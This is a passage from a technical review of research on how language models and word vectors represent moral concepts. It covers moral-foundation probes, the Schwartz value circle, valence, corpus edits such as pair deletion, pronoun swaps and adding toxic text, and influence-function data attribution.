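The model seems to learn what the moral foundations have in common first, and then gradually to distinguish them. We would expect this order if it learned the largest components of a co-occurrence table first. But many theories of learning predict that broad distinctions come before fine ones, and the study did not check whether the shared moral component is large in the co-occurrence counts from OLMo's training text.

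The study found no sign of the split between individualizing and binding foundations. In the cosines published for one middle layer, pairs of foundations average 0.265 within a group and 0.26 across groups. The study ranked the theory's split among all ten ways of dividing six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not have fallen below 0.10 even if that split had come first. In the smallest model, it never ranked higher than fourth, and the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. A small grouping effect could still exist, because the test would have missed it.

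The study also grouped sentences by their hidden states without using the labels. These groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The foundations are therefore easy to find with the labels, but they are not the main way moral sentences differ.

Conflicts between foundations are even harder to predict. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma. In one that sets care against authority, for example, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Even at the best layer, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for only 12% of the dilemma's direction on average, compared with 4% for foundations not involved. Much of the remainder may reflect style, since the dilemmas are very short stories and the sentences used for individual foundations are plain statements. Still, a forecast that correctly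 predicted the directions of all six foundations would leave most of the dilemma direction unexplained.

### Where the two studies disagree

The studies disagree most obviously about how well the foundations can be detected. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were nearly perfect, while Yu and colleagues' directions did only slightly better than guessing. The test material probably explains most of this difference. Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes on new sentences from the same generator, each paired with a neutral twin, whereas the Reddit posts differed from the scenarios in length, style and subject. The probe directions also transferred to the dilemma stories, where the moral version scored higher than its neutral twin more than 90% of the time. However, a language model had written those stories in matched pairs too.

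A further check suggests that a direction depends more on the dataset it was computed from than on the foundation it represents. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the published scenarios that Yu and colleagues had started from. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. By comparison, directions for different foundations in the original dataset, computed by the same method, had an average cosine of about 0.41.

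Part of this is noise, because each new direction is based on only five scenarios. The cosines are also well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But anyone predicting an authority direction from word counts has to specify which one.

The two studies also group the foundations differently. Yu and colleagues found sanctity on its own, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's most consistent finding was that sanctity clustered with care, which happened at 10 of 16 layers. The suggested explanation for this pairing is that both foundations are about protecting something vulnerable.

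The published cosines make this disagreement look smaller. At the one middle layer, loyalty and authority are the closest pair (0.33), and fairness is closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). Care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations (0.23 and 0.24). These results all match the pattern in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Clustering assigns every item to a group, so at other layers it may pair care with sanctity because neither is close to the other foundations. The cosines differ by only a few hundredths, though, and probes trained on a slightly different sample of sentences might rank the pairs differently.

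Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson both attribute the geometry to the statistics of the training text, but neither study measures that link. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure "reflects corpus statistics" because it does not follow the grouping from psychology and looks similar in two model designs trained on comparable text. Neither study shows whether counts of word pairs would be enough to explain the geometry.

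### Looking for the value circle

The Schwartz value circle makes more detailed predictions than Moral Foundations Theory because it specifies how far apart every pair of values should be. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in three assistant models. They collected the models' responses to 26,334 real user questions, once with no added instruction and once with an instruction to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, they computed one direction per condition by contrasting responses that expressed the value with responses that did not, then kept what the two directions had in common.

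To measure the fit, they rotated and rescaled the arrangement of values to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match. They repeated the procedure with random directions, with shuffled value labels, and with the ten values merged into four broad groups.

| Model | Four groups | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
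| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

Four points are easy to fit to a circle if we can rotate and rescale them, so even random directions score above 0.5. With ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions. Han and colleagues rely more on the comparison with shuffled labels, which all three models beat, but random directions also beat the shuffled labels. The results are therefore decent evidence for the circle in Qwen2.5-7B and weak evidence for it in the other two models.

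In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found a clearer circle in base models. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18° apart, and 200 examples per value. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them on the circle, so it is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers compared these predictions with the measured cosines for all 190 pairs.

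In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for ordinary differences between average hidden states and 0.51 for differences computed from the features of a sparse autoencoder, compared with a baseline of 0.22 for raw hidden states. The correlation was lower in the assistant version (0.33 at best, against a baseline of 0.13). It was higher in larger models, rising from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another for what appears to be the same method, so the details of the set-up probably matter.

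A correlation of 0.51 means the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, exaggerates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the 20 labels many times and measuring the fit each time would be a better test.

The labels might also produce part of the circle. Most of the examples come from a collection of arguments that annotators could label with several values. If they labelled an argument for free school meals with both benevolence and universalism, it could contribute to both directions and make them more alike. Annotators probably combine neighbouring values more often than opposing ones, which would place neighbours close together whatever the model had learned.

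Abootorabi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a subset that favoured arguments with a single label. The correlations fell but remained significant, and the baseline fell too. The circle still appeared when they paraphrased every question and answer, so it does not depend on the exact wording.

How strongly value directions correlate with the circle depends on how the researcher computes them. Some methods adjust a direction until it changes the model's answers, instead of averaging hidden states. In the same base model, these directions changed the answers almost as much as the averaged ones, but their correlations with the circle were only 0.03 to 0.12, and none were significant. Word counts might therefore predict one kind of value direction but not another.

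The same study offers the only positive evidence for the individualizing and binding groups. Cosines within a group exceeded those between groups by up to 0.10, compared with 0.005 for the OLMo probes. The groups differed slightly, however, because Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of Moral Foundations Theory that divides fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). They grouped equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and sanctity.

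This could help to reconcile the results. If most of the fairness scenarios in the fourteen-model study are about cheating, they are closer to proportionality, and we would expect to find them near authority. But this would not explain why sanctity stood apart. The evidence for the grouping is also weak. There are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into groups of two and four, so a test against all of them could not give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067.

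### How much of the structure is valence

A simpler possible explanation for all of these results is that "moral" directions mostly measure how good or bad something is. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. They found that three dimensions captured most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

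Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in the fixed word vectors at the lowest level of language models. They used ten pairs of antonyms to define each of 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and placed 301 words on every scale. The words' positions correlated with Americans' survey ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. In Google's Gemma 3 models, three components accounted for 40–55% of the variation across the scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first component was evaluation, and the scale most closely tied to it was bad–good.

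The kind–cruel scale therefore overlaps with many other scales that have a better and a worse end. Because these fixed vectors resemble word2vec's, a forecast from counts is most likely to work on them. But evaluation is the first component only among scales that researchers chose because people use them to judge things. Across the whole vocabulary of Wikipedia, the first component corresponded to personal names.

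Valence is prominent in hidden states as well. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in the base model Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 short stories written by another model. The main component had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.48 in the fixed word vectors. For arousal, which separates excitement from calm, the correlation was 0.18 in the fixed vectors and 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model.

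Hollowell cites earlier research that found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of ordinary word vectors. Together, these results suggest that much of the valence in a model's geometry could follow from word counts, while arousal depends more on context. Moral concepts may behave differently from emotions, but the same method would be easy to apply to them. A researcher can first measure moral directions in the fixed vectors and then see what the later layers add.

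In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models use one direction for an even broader range of judgements. They asked the assistant model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The largest component of its hidden states correlated with its answers at 0.89. They also computed one axis from judgements of whether words were positive or negative, and another from judgements of whether statements about alphabetical order were true. Positions along the largest component correlated at 0.964 with those on the word axis and 0.995 with those on the alphabetical-order axis.

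One explanation is that the model represents goodness and truth in much the same way, though correlations tend to be very high whenever the items fall into two clear groups, as true and false statements do. A less striking explanation is that the axis represents the answer the model is about to give, since "support", "positive" and "true" are all ways of agreeing. A researcher who asks a model whether stealing is wrong and then trains a probe on its hidden states may therefore find a direction for yes and no rather than for right and wrong. The two studies of moral foundations are less exposed to this problem because they gave the models sentences to read without asking for a judgment.

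The directions for the moral foundations could still partly reflect ordinary valence, or how good or bad something is in general. Yu and colleagues checked for this by scoring their scenarios with VADER, a program that rates a text's sentiment mainly from a list of words. Scenarios for the foundations did not score consistently lower than breaches of convention, and those for loyalty scored higher (0.21, compared with 0.01). But the loyalty scenarios describe disloyal acts, so their positive score shows that VADER rates the wording rather than how bad the act is. For example, "He sold his best friend's secrets" contains the positive words "best" and "friend". Comparing the foundations with breaches of convention is a better safeguard against valence than the VADER check, because breaking a convention is also mildly bad.

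The probe study lacks this protection because it contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones. Sentiment was one of its six non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept can't show whether emotional concepts in general share a component. Testing that would require several kinds of unpleasant but non-moral sentences, such as ones about toothache, storms or lost luggage, each paired with a neutral counterpart. If the directions for these kinds also had an average cosine of about 0.26, the component shared by the moral foundations might be only emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson mentions a control of this kind and acknowledges not having run it.

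The six foundation directions are about 75° apart, but they would nearly coincide if valence explained everything. Valence also explains the Schwartz circle poorly, because most people regard almost all of the 20 values as good. The differences between the directions could reflect moral distinctions, or topics such as families, governments and churches.

In the invented four-word language, "kind" and "fair" had a cosine of 0.33. If we delete the good/bad component (valence) from both vectors, the cosine becomes −0.33, because their different topics now outweigh what they share. A researcher could run the same check on a real model by computing a valence direction from non-moral words, removing it from each foundation's direction and measuring the angles again. If the shared component disappeared, valence would be the likely explanation.

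### The missing corpus baseline

None of these studies predicts its results from the word counts of a training corpus. No published study appears to calculate the geometry of moral concepts from such counts and compare it with the geometry in a language model. Karkada and colleagues, and Nava and Wyart, have made this kind of comparison for calendar months, years, places and word hierarchies, so methods for it already exist.

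The nearest evidence comes from word vectors trained on other text. In Ramezani and Xu's comparison with labelled news articles, word2vec did much better on care than on loyalty. Yu and colleagues also found loyalty the hardest foundation to detect in base models. Perhaps loyalty has less distinctive vocabulary than the other foundations, which would make it harder to detect with either counts or language models. But a single match could be a coincidence, or people may label loyalty less consistently.

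The OLMo models would allow a proper test because their training text is public. A researcher could compute M* from that text for a large vocabulary, derive word vectors from it, and represent each sentence in the probe study by the average of its words' vectors. Training the same six probes on these averages would give six directions, and the 15 cosines between them could be compared with the 15 from the hidden states. Because averaging discards word order, a close match would show that word counts are nearly enough to produce this part of the geometry.

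Six foundations can be matched with six labels in 720 ways, so a test that shuffles the labels could reach a much lower p-value than the test of the two groups. But six foundations give only 15 pairs, so a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The 20 Schwartz values give 190 pairs and would make a more sensitive test. In both cases the forecast should also have to beat one based on valence alone, and the researcher should choose the layer using sentences that are not in the test.

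A match could still come from the sentences instead of the corpus. If the sentences about loyalty and authority both mention soldiers, their directions may be similar in any representation that records which words are present, including one that assigns each word a random vector. Random word vectors should therefore be another baseline. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements at step 0 come close to this baseline, because an untrained model has random vectors. The mean cosine between the foundations was 0.06 at step 0 and 0.26 after training, which suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce most of the similarity.

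## Removing, rewriting and reweighting existing text

A correlation between word counts and a model's geometry can have many causes. Merullo and colleagues found that relations whose terms frequently co-occur tend to be represented linearly in a model. But these relations usually involve well-known facts, which also appear in more phrasings and more kinds of document. A corpus intervention can separate these explanations. The researcher changes the counts, trains again from the same starting point and compares the two models. If nothing else has changed, any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the edit, though the edited text may not be the only cause.

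An edit usually changes several things at once. Deleting a sentence that contains both "loyalty" and "betrayal" removes a co-occurrence of the two words, but it also removes one use of each word and the rest of the sentence. Researchers can add other text to compensate and check that the model's unrelated abilities haven't changed.

These experiments also take a lot of computation because every edit needs its own training run. For *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (2020), Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos prepared 156 versions of their corpora and trained 184 sets of word vectors, which took about 1,980 hours on a 48-core computer. Training a language model takes far more computation than training word vectors, so researchers usually edit the text for only a short stretch of training or use a small model.

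### Deleting word pairs

Chiang and colleagues tested whether word2vec can learn that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal if the two words never appear in the same sentence. For each of 26 relations, they deleted every sentence containing a known pair, trained new vectors and tested them on analogies. In a second version, they replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair, so that both words remained about as common as before. In a stricter version, they did the same for every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as "Lisbon" and "Spain".

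The table shows the percentage of analogies that the vectors completed correctly, for a corpus of web text with about 100 million sentences.

| Relation | Original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two listed words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 72.9 |
| People and occupations (Plato, philosopher) | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 34.9 |
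| Antonyms of degree (aware, unaware) | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 22.1 |
| Either/or antonyms (before, after) | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 35.1 |

Accuracy fell only slightly for most relations. It fell more for capitals, but the errors were mostly near misses. For the analogy "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?", Madrid dropped to fifth place, behind other Spanish cities such as Barcelona and Valencia. The remaining text still contained evidence that Madrid was a large Spanish city, but weaker evidence that it was the capital.

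When Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the list of people and occupations, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0%. With the replacement sentences, it fell only to 34.9%. Most of the damage therefore came from having less text about those people and occupations, rather than from losing the co-occurrences.

Antonyms matter most for moral words, and their scores rose in the harsher version. This may be because co-occurrence pulls opposites together, so removing it should make the contrast between them clearer. But for the either/or antonyms, this version replaced 42 million sentences, about 40% of the corpus, so something else could have caused the improvement.

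In their test on the months, Karkada and colleagues edited the table of counts instead of the text. They set every co-occurrence count between two months to the level expected by chance, which makes the entry in M* zero. Deleting the sentences would go further and lower the entry to −2. The circle remained in 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the similarities among the months' vectors closely matched the erased month-to-month entries.

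To check that seasonal words could supply the missing information, they built a much smaller table of only the 12 months and ten such words, again leaving out which months occur together. The months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order.

### How large an edit has to be

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which every seasonal word has its own time of year. If t_i is the time of year for word i, the probability of the word in text about time t is

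P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g is highest at zero, so "ski" is most common in text about winter. Two words co-occur often if they are associated with similar times of year, even if neither is a month. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues for the yearly pattern are proportional to N. There are only 144 cells for pairs of months regardless of N, so erasing them has less effect as N grows.

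In the invented four-word language, "kind" and "fair" have an entry of 0.4 in M*. Deleting every sentence in which they co-occur lowers the entry to −2, a change of 2.4. The leading eigenvalues are 2.4 for good/bad and 1.6 for care/fairness, a gap of 0.8. The change is three times as large as this gap, so it can rearrange the table's main patterns. The cosine between "kind" and "fair" falls from 0.33 to −0.91, and the strongest pattern becomes a contrast between these two virtues.

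Now suppose the language has 400 words, with 100 that behave like "kind", 100 like "cruel", 100 like "fair" and 100 like "unjust". Every eigenvalue is 100 times as large, so the good/bad eigenvalue is 240, the care/fairness eigenvalue is 160 and the gap between them is 80. Deleting the co-occurrences of one word like "kind" with one word like "fair" still changes their entry by only 2.4.

Two standard theorems limit how much such an edit can change the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Both use the edit's size, defined as the most that the edited cells alone can stretch any set of scores, which is 2.4 for a single pair. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than this amount. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, an eigenvector turns very little if the edit is small compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the others. Here the good/bad direction can turn by at most 2°, and a direct calculation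 gives less than 0.1°. If the vectors have three dimensions, even the cosine between the two edited words falls only from 0.33 to 0.31.

Longer vectors can reflect the edit. In the 400-word language, the first three dimensions contain all the original patterns, so a fourth would represent only the missing pair, and the cosine between those two words would fall to about −0.35. In a real corpus, thousands of other patterns could fill the extra dimensions instead. Korchinski and colleagues found the same effect when they erased whole families of analogy pairs from Wikipedia counts. Accuracy hardly changed for vectors of moderate length, but analogies eventually failed in very long ones because erasing the cells had added eigenvectors that were mostly noise.

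They also proved that the leading eigenvectors survive even if we erase every pair of words that differ only in one attribute, such as king and queen or man and woman. In their model, the eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, while the size of the edit grows at most with its square root because each word loses only one partner. For 1,024 words, that is roughly 1,024 against 32, apart from constant factors.

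The number of partners each word loses can matter more than the total number of deleted pairs. Suppose we delete all co-occurrences between 33 of the "kind" words and 33 of the "fair" words. This affects 1,089 pairs, or 1.4% of the total, and the edit has a size of 33 × 2.4, or about 79, nearly as large as the gap of 80. The same change to 1,089 randomly chosen pairs would have a size of only about 15.

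The theorems no longer guarantee much for the concentrated edit, so we calculate its effect directly. The good/bad direction turns by about 6° and remains the strongest pattern, but the cosine between an edited "kind" word and an edited "fair" word falls from 0.33 to −0.46. A large edit can therefore change how particular groups of words relate without removing the general contrast between good and bad.

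Deleting a few offensive pairings should change a model's geometry very little. Suppose a developer removes every sentence that contains both the name of an ethnic group and the word "criminal". If the name still appears near "gang", "arrest" and "prison", its vector will remain close to that of "criminal". A check that counted only direct co-occurrences would miss this link. To weaken it, the developer would have to change the text around the group's name much more broadly. Deletion could have more effect on a rare word with few other neighbours, because a handful of sentences may contain most of what a model can learn about it.

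### Retraining part of a language model

These calculations apply to word vectors. To test similar edits on language models, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a procedure with three stages:

1. Select test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at a particular point in training.
2. Find the documents in the preceding stretch of training text that might be responsible.
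3. Change those documents, restart training from the last saved version of the model before them, and compare the result with the original.

This requires the training text in its original order and many saved versions of the model. OLMo 2 provides both, and the researchers used its versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Retraining on identical text gave slightly different results each time, which they attribute to how training is divided among many processors. They therefore repeated every condition three or five times.

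Their first study was about facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They selected facts that the model began answering correctly after a given stretch of training and kept answering correctly later. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object with an unrelated document, almost always of exactly the same length. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents.

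The model learned fewer of the selected facts, but its accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When Nadkarni and colleagues instead replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents, the model did not learn the selected facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the edits did not just make the model worse in general.

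Conversely, moving documents that mentioned both terms from the next stretch of training into the current one helped the model learn some facts earlier, but not all. Co-occurrence is therefore only part of what causes a model to learn facts.

Word vectors survive deletions because other words provide the same information, and this may also explain why the model still learned many facts. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers edited only one stretch of training, so the model may have learned from the same pairs in earlier stretches. It could also have combined information from several documents. Deleting the pairs from the entire corpus would help to separate these explanations, but it would take much more computation. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of deletion removed 30% of the training text, enough to change the mix of topics as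 well as remove the pairs.

Facts are also harder to learn indirectly than moral attributes. Many words suggest that Madrid is a Spanish city, but fewer show that it is the capital, whereas whether "cruel" is a term of praise or blame affects almost every context in which it appears. We therefore expect deleting particular pairs to affect what a model learns about good and bad less than what it learns about capitals.

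Many moral questions do not contain two names that a researcher could search for. A second study of exam questions had the same problem. For each question, the researchers searched for the 1,000 most relevant documents and replaced them. Accuracy on the selected questions fell by 13 to 42 percentage points with a keyword search, and by 4 to 30 points with a search based on vectors from a neural network. In every case the model still did far better than the baseline. Many of the documents were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, so part of the remaining accuracy may be due to a poor search. Removing all the text from which a model learns about fairness would be difficult for the same reason.

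### Swapping pronouns

Swapping words changes which ones co-occur but leaves most of the text in place. In *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models for studying how training works, Stella Biderman and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns late in training and measured how often the models preferred the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they repeated the swap over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of the training text.

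The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites, so changing the pronouns overcorrected its associations. The experiment does not provide a formula for how much text a developer would need to change to produce a neutral association.

Nadkarni and colleagues used a more selective swap. Their test sentences mention two occupations and one pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model has to decide whom the pronoun refers to. They selected sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other. They then found training documents that mentioned the occupations in these sentences and changed every stereotyped pronoun in those documents, whether or not it referred to someone with that occupation.

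The edit changed between 4.5% and 12.1% of documents but no more than 0.7% of tokens. It reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences for both model sizes and both male and female stereotypes. The evidence is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the researchers had only 29 test pairs for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

*Pythia* suggests that the swap has more effect on larger models, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues found a larger reduction in bias in their smaller model. That model started with more bias and trained on the edited text for 500 steps instead of 150, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

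The pronoun swap is consistent with the finding that deleting word pairs does little, because it changed the pronouns throughout every document that mentioned the occupations, so each occupation lost many of its gendered contexts at once. "He" and "she" are also among the most common signs of gender in English, while a moral attribute such as cruelty has no equivalent pair of words. Replacing "cruel" with "kind" everywhere would leave the descriptions of beatings and betrayals in the text, and the model would probably learn to associate "kind" with them.

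Developers can also add swapped sentences without removing the originals. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small models trained on little text, which take little compute to train repeatedly. For every sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. This largely prevented the growth in bias seen during ordinary training. When they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, bias fell only slightly, so most of the benefit came from balancing the counts. Models trained on either enlarged corpus learned some grammar more slowly at first, but those trained on the balanced one nearly caught up.

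### Adding toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer who removes too much cruel or abusive text from the corpus, hoping the model will avoid such behavior, can make the model harder to correct later. The paper's argument is about how clearly a model separates a concept from others.

A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concept directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have a cosine of 0.8, moving a hidden state 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from medicine, which could damage the model's answers about health.

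The researchers first used a toy model to test how entanglement depends on the amount of text. The training data consisted of 12 sequences produced by three simple repeating processes, and the model had only four dimensions to represent them. The average entanglement of 12 directions in four dimensions cannot be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43. In the trained models it was about 0.8 for sequences that appeared often. Sequences from a process that contributed little data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the others as the researchers increased that process's share of the data.

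Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of filtered web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. They trained two models for each share, and each run took up to 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Probes trained on the attention heads, the components in each layer that pass information between words, tested how well the models represented toxicity. The probes classified 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. Their average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none. The improvement is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters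 because the steering method changes only the 30 best heads.

The researchers conclude that toxicity is less entangled in models trained on toxic text, but they measured entanglement directly only in the toy model. The probe results support the conclusion only indirectly, because a probe can become more accurate when the representations of toxic and non-toxic text lie further apart, even if the direction between them overlaps with other concepts as much as before.

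The effects on later detoxification are much larger. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10% 4chan text. The prompts come from a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means that detoxification has damaged the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse responses.

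| Detoxification method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the model that had not, as we would expect, but with any of these methods it was less toxic. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than with strong steering of the other model. This is the fairest comparison because it takes the damage into account. Strong steering of the 4chan model nearly eliminated toxicity but did the most damage.

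Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the model with no 4chan text. Li and colleagues expect the best share to depend on the model and the corpus. They also started with an unusually clean corpus. Most web corpora already contain some abusive text, so adding more might help less, or not at all.

A word-count theory based on M* would not have predicted the benefit of more toxic text. Suppose two insults appear only in toxic text, and equally often throughout it. If toxic text makes up 10% of the corpus, the insults co-occur about 10 times as often as expected by chance, and their entry in M* is 1.64. If it makes up 1%, the ratio is about 100 and the entry rises to 1.96. Rarer toxic text therefore gives a slightly stronger association. The benefit must come from something else, such as how much of its limited capacity the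 model devotes to the topic during training. This fits the finding by Merullo and colleagues that linear relations go with high raw counts. A forecast for a language model may therefore have to take into account the number of co-occurrences as well as their ratio to chance.

### Removing bad examples of a moral concept

If a developer removed every example of vice from the training text, the model could lose the direction that separates good from bad. In the four-word language, removing "cruel" and "unjust" leaves a table with only "kind" and "fair", with an entry of 1.2 for each word with itself and 0.4 for the pair. This table has two eigenvectors. One gives both words the same score and has an eigenvalue of 1.6, and the other separates care from fairness and has an eigenvalue of 0.8. Neither separates good from bad, so a model of this text would have no direction for steering away from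 vice.

Real filtering is never so complete, and the robustness argument suggests that a general contrast between good and bad would survive the loss of many examples. A specific concept that depends on a small part of the corpus is at greater risk. If a developer removed nearly every account of a particular kind of coercion, a model might fail to recognize it, even if the model represented cruelty in general clearly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity.

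This doesn't mean that developers should add abusive text to every corpus. The 10% model was more toxic before correction, so it would be a worse choice for a developer who planned to release the base model or did not trust the correction. The experiments also measured toxic language, which is easier to recognize than most moral failings. A polite argument for cheating a customer might contain no toxic words. Nobody has shown that adding examples of dishonesty or disloyalty makes those traits easier to remove.

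How a text treats bad behaviour probably matters too. A torturer's boast and the court judgment that condemned him share much of their vocabulary, so filtering by keywords could remove both, and pair counts largely fail to distinguish them. A developer could instead keep such texts and label them. Li and colleagues tested two labelling methods from earlier research, which add a toxicity score or a short description to the training text and then prompt the model for non-toxic writing. On the statements about demographic groups, these reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic replies, the labels reduced toxicity only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 20.1 for weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

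## Tracing values back to training documents

Data attribution starts with a property of a trained model, such as an association between men and science, and estimates which training documents are responsible. A corpus intervention works in the opposite direction, changing the text and then measuring the model. In principle, researchers could find each document's influence by deleting only that document, retraining the model and measuring the difference, but this would take a million training runs for a corpus of a million documents.

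Researchers use three methods that take less computation than retraining the model. Influence functions estimate how a property of the model would change if a document had more or less weight in training. Text matching finds training documents that share phrases with a model's answers. Corpus audits measure which opinions a corpus contains and compare them with the model's. Only influence functions estimate cause and effect, and retraining is the best way to check their estimates.

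### How an influence function works

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average prediction error, or loss, as small as possible. If we slightly increase the weight of one document z, the best parameters shift a little, and so does any property f that depends on them. The influence of z on f is the rate of this change:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the document's loss, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The first term, ∇f(θ), is the gradient of the property. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Its inverse reduces the shift in directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

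In an invented model with two parameters, the gradient of f is (2, 1), the gradient of the document's loss is (−1, 3), and the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second. Per unit of extra weight, the document moves the first parameter by 1 and the second by −0.3, so f changes by 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.7. If we ignored the curvature, we would get 2 − 3 = −1 and wrongly conclude that the document lowers f. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so deleting this one should lower f by about 0.0017.

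The formula works for any property that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as a WEAT score, the position of a story about cruelty along the care direction, or the cosine between the care and authority directions. But it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the change in weight is small.

### From a WEAT score to newspaper articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. They worked with GloVe, which fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. The count table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so deleting a document subtracts its table from the total.

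The Hessian was the main difficulty. GloVe learns two vectors and two constants for every word, so for the larger of their two corpora H would have had about 86 million rows and as many columns. The researchers simplified the problem by treating one set of vectors and all the constants as fixed. Each remaining word vector then depends only on its own row of counts, and H separates into one small block per word. Their calculation for a document has four steps:

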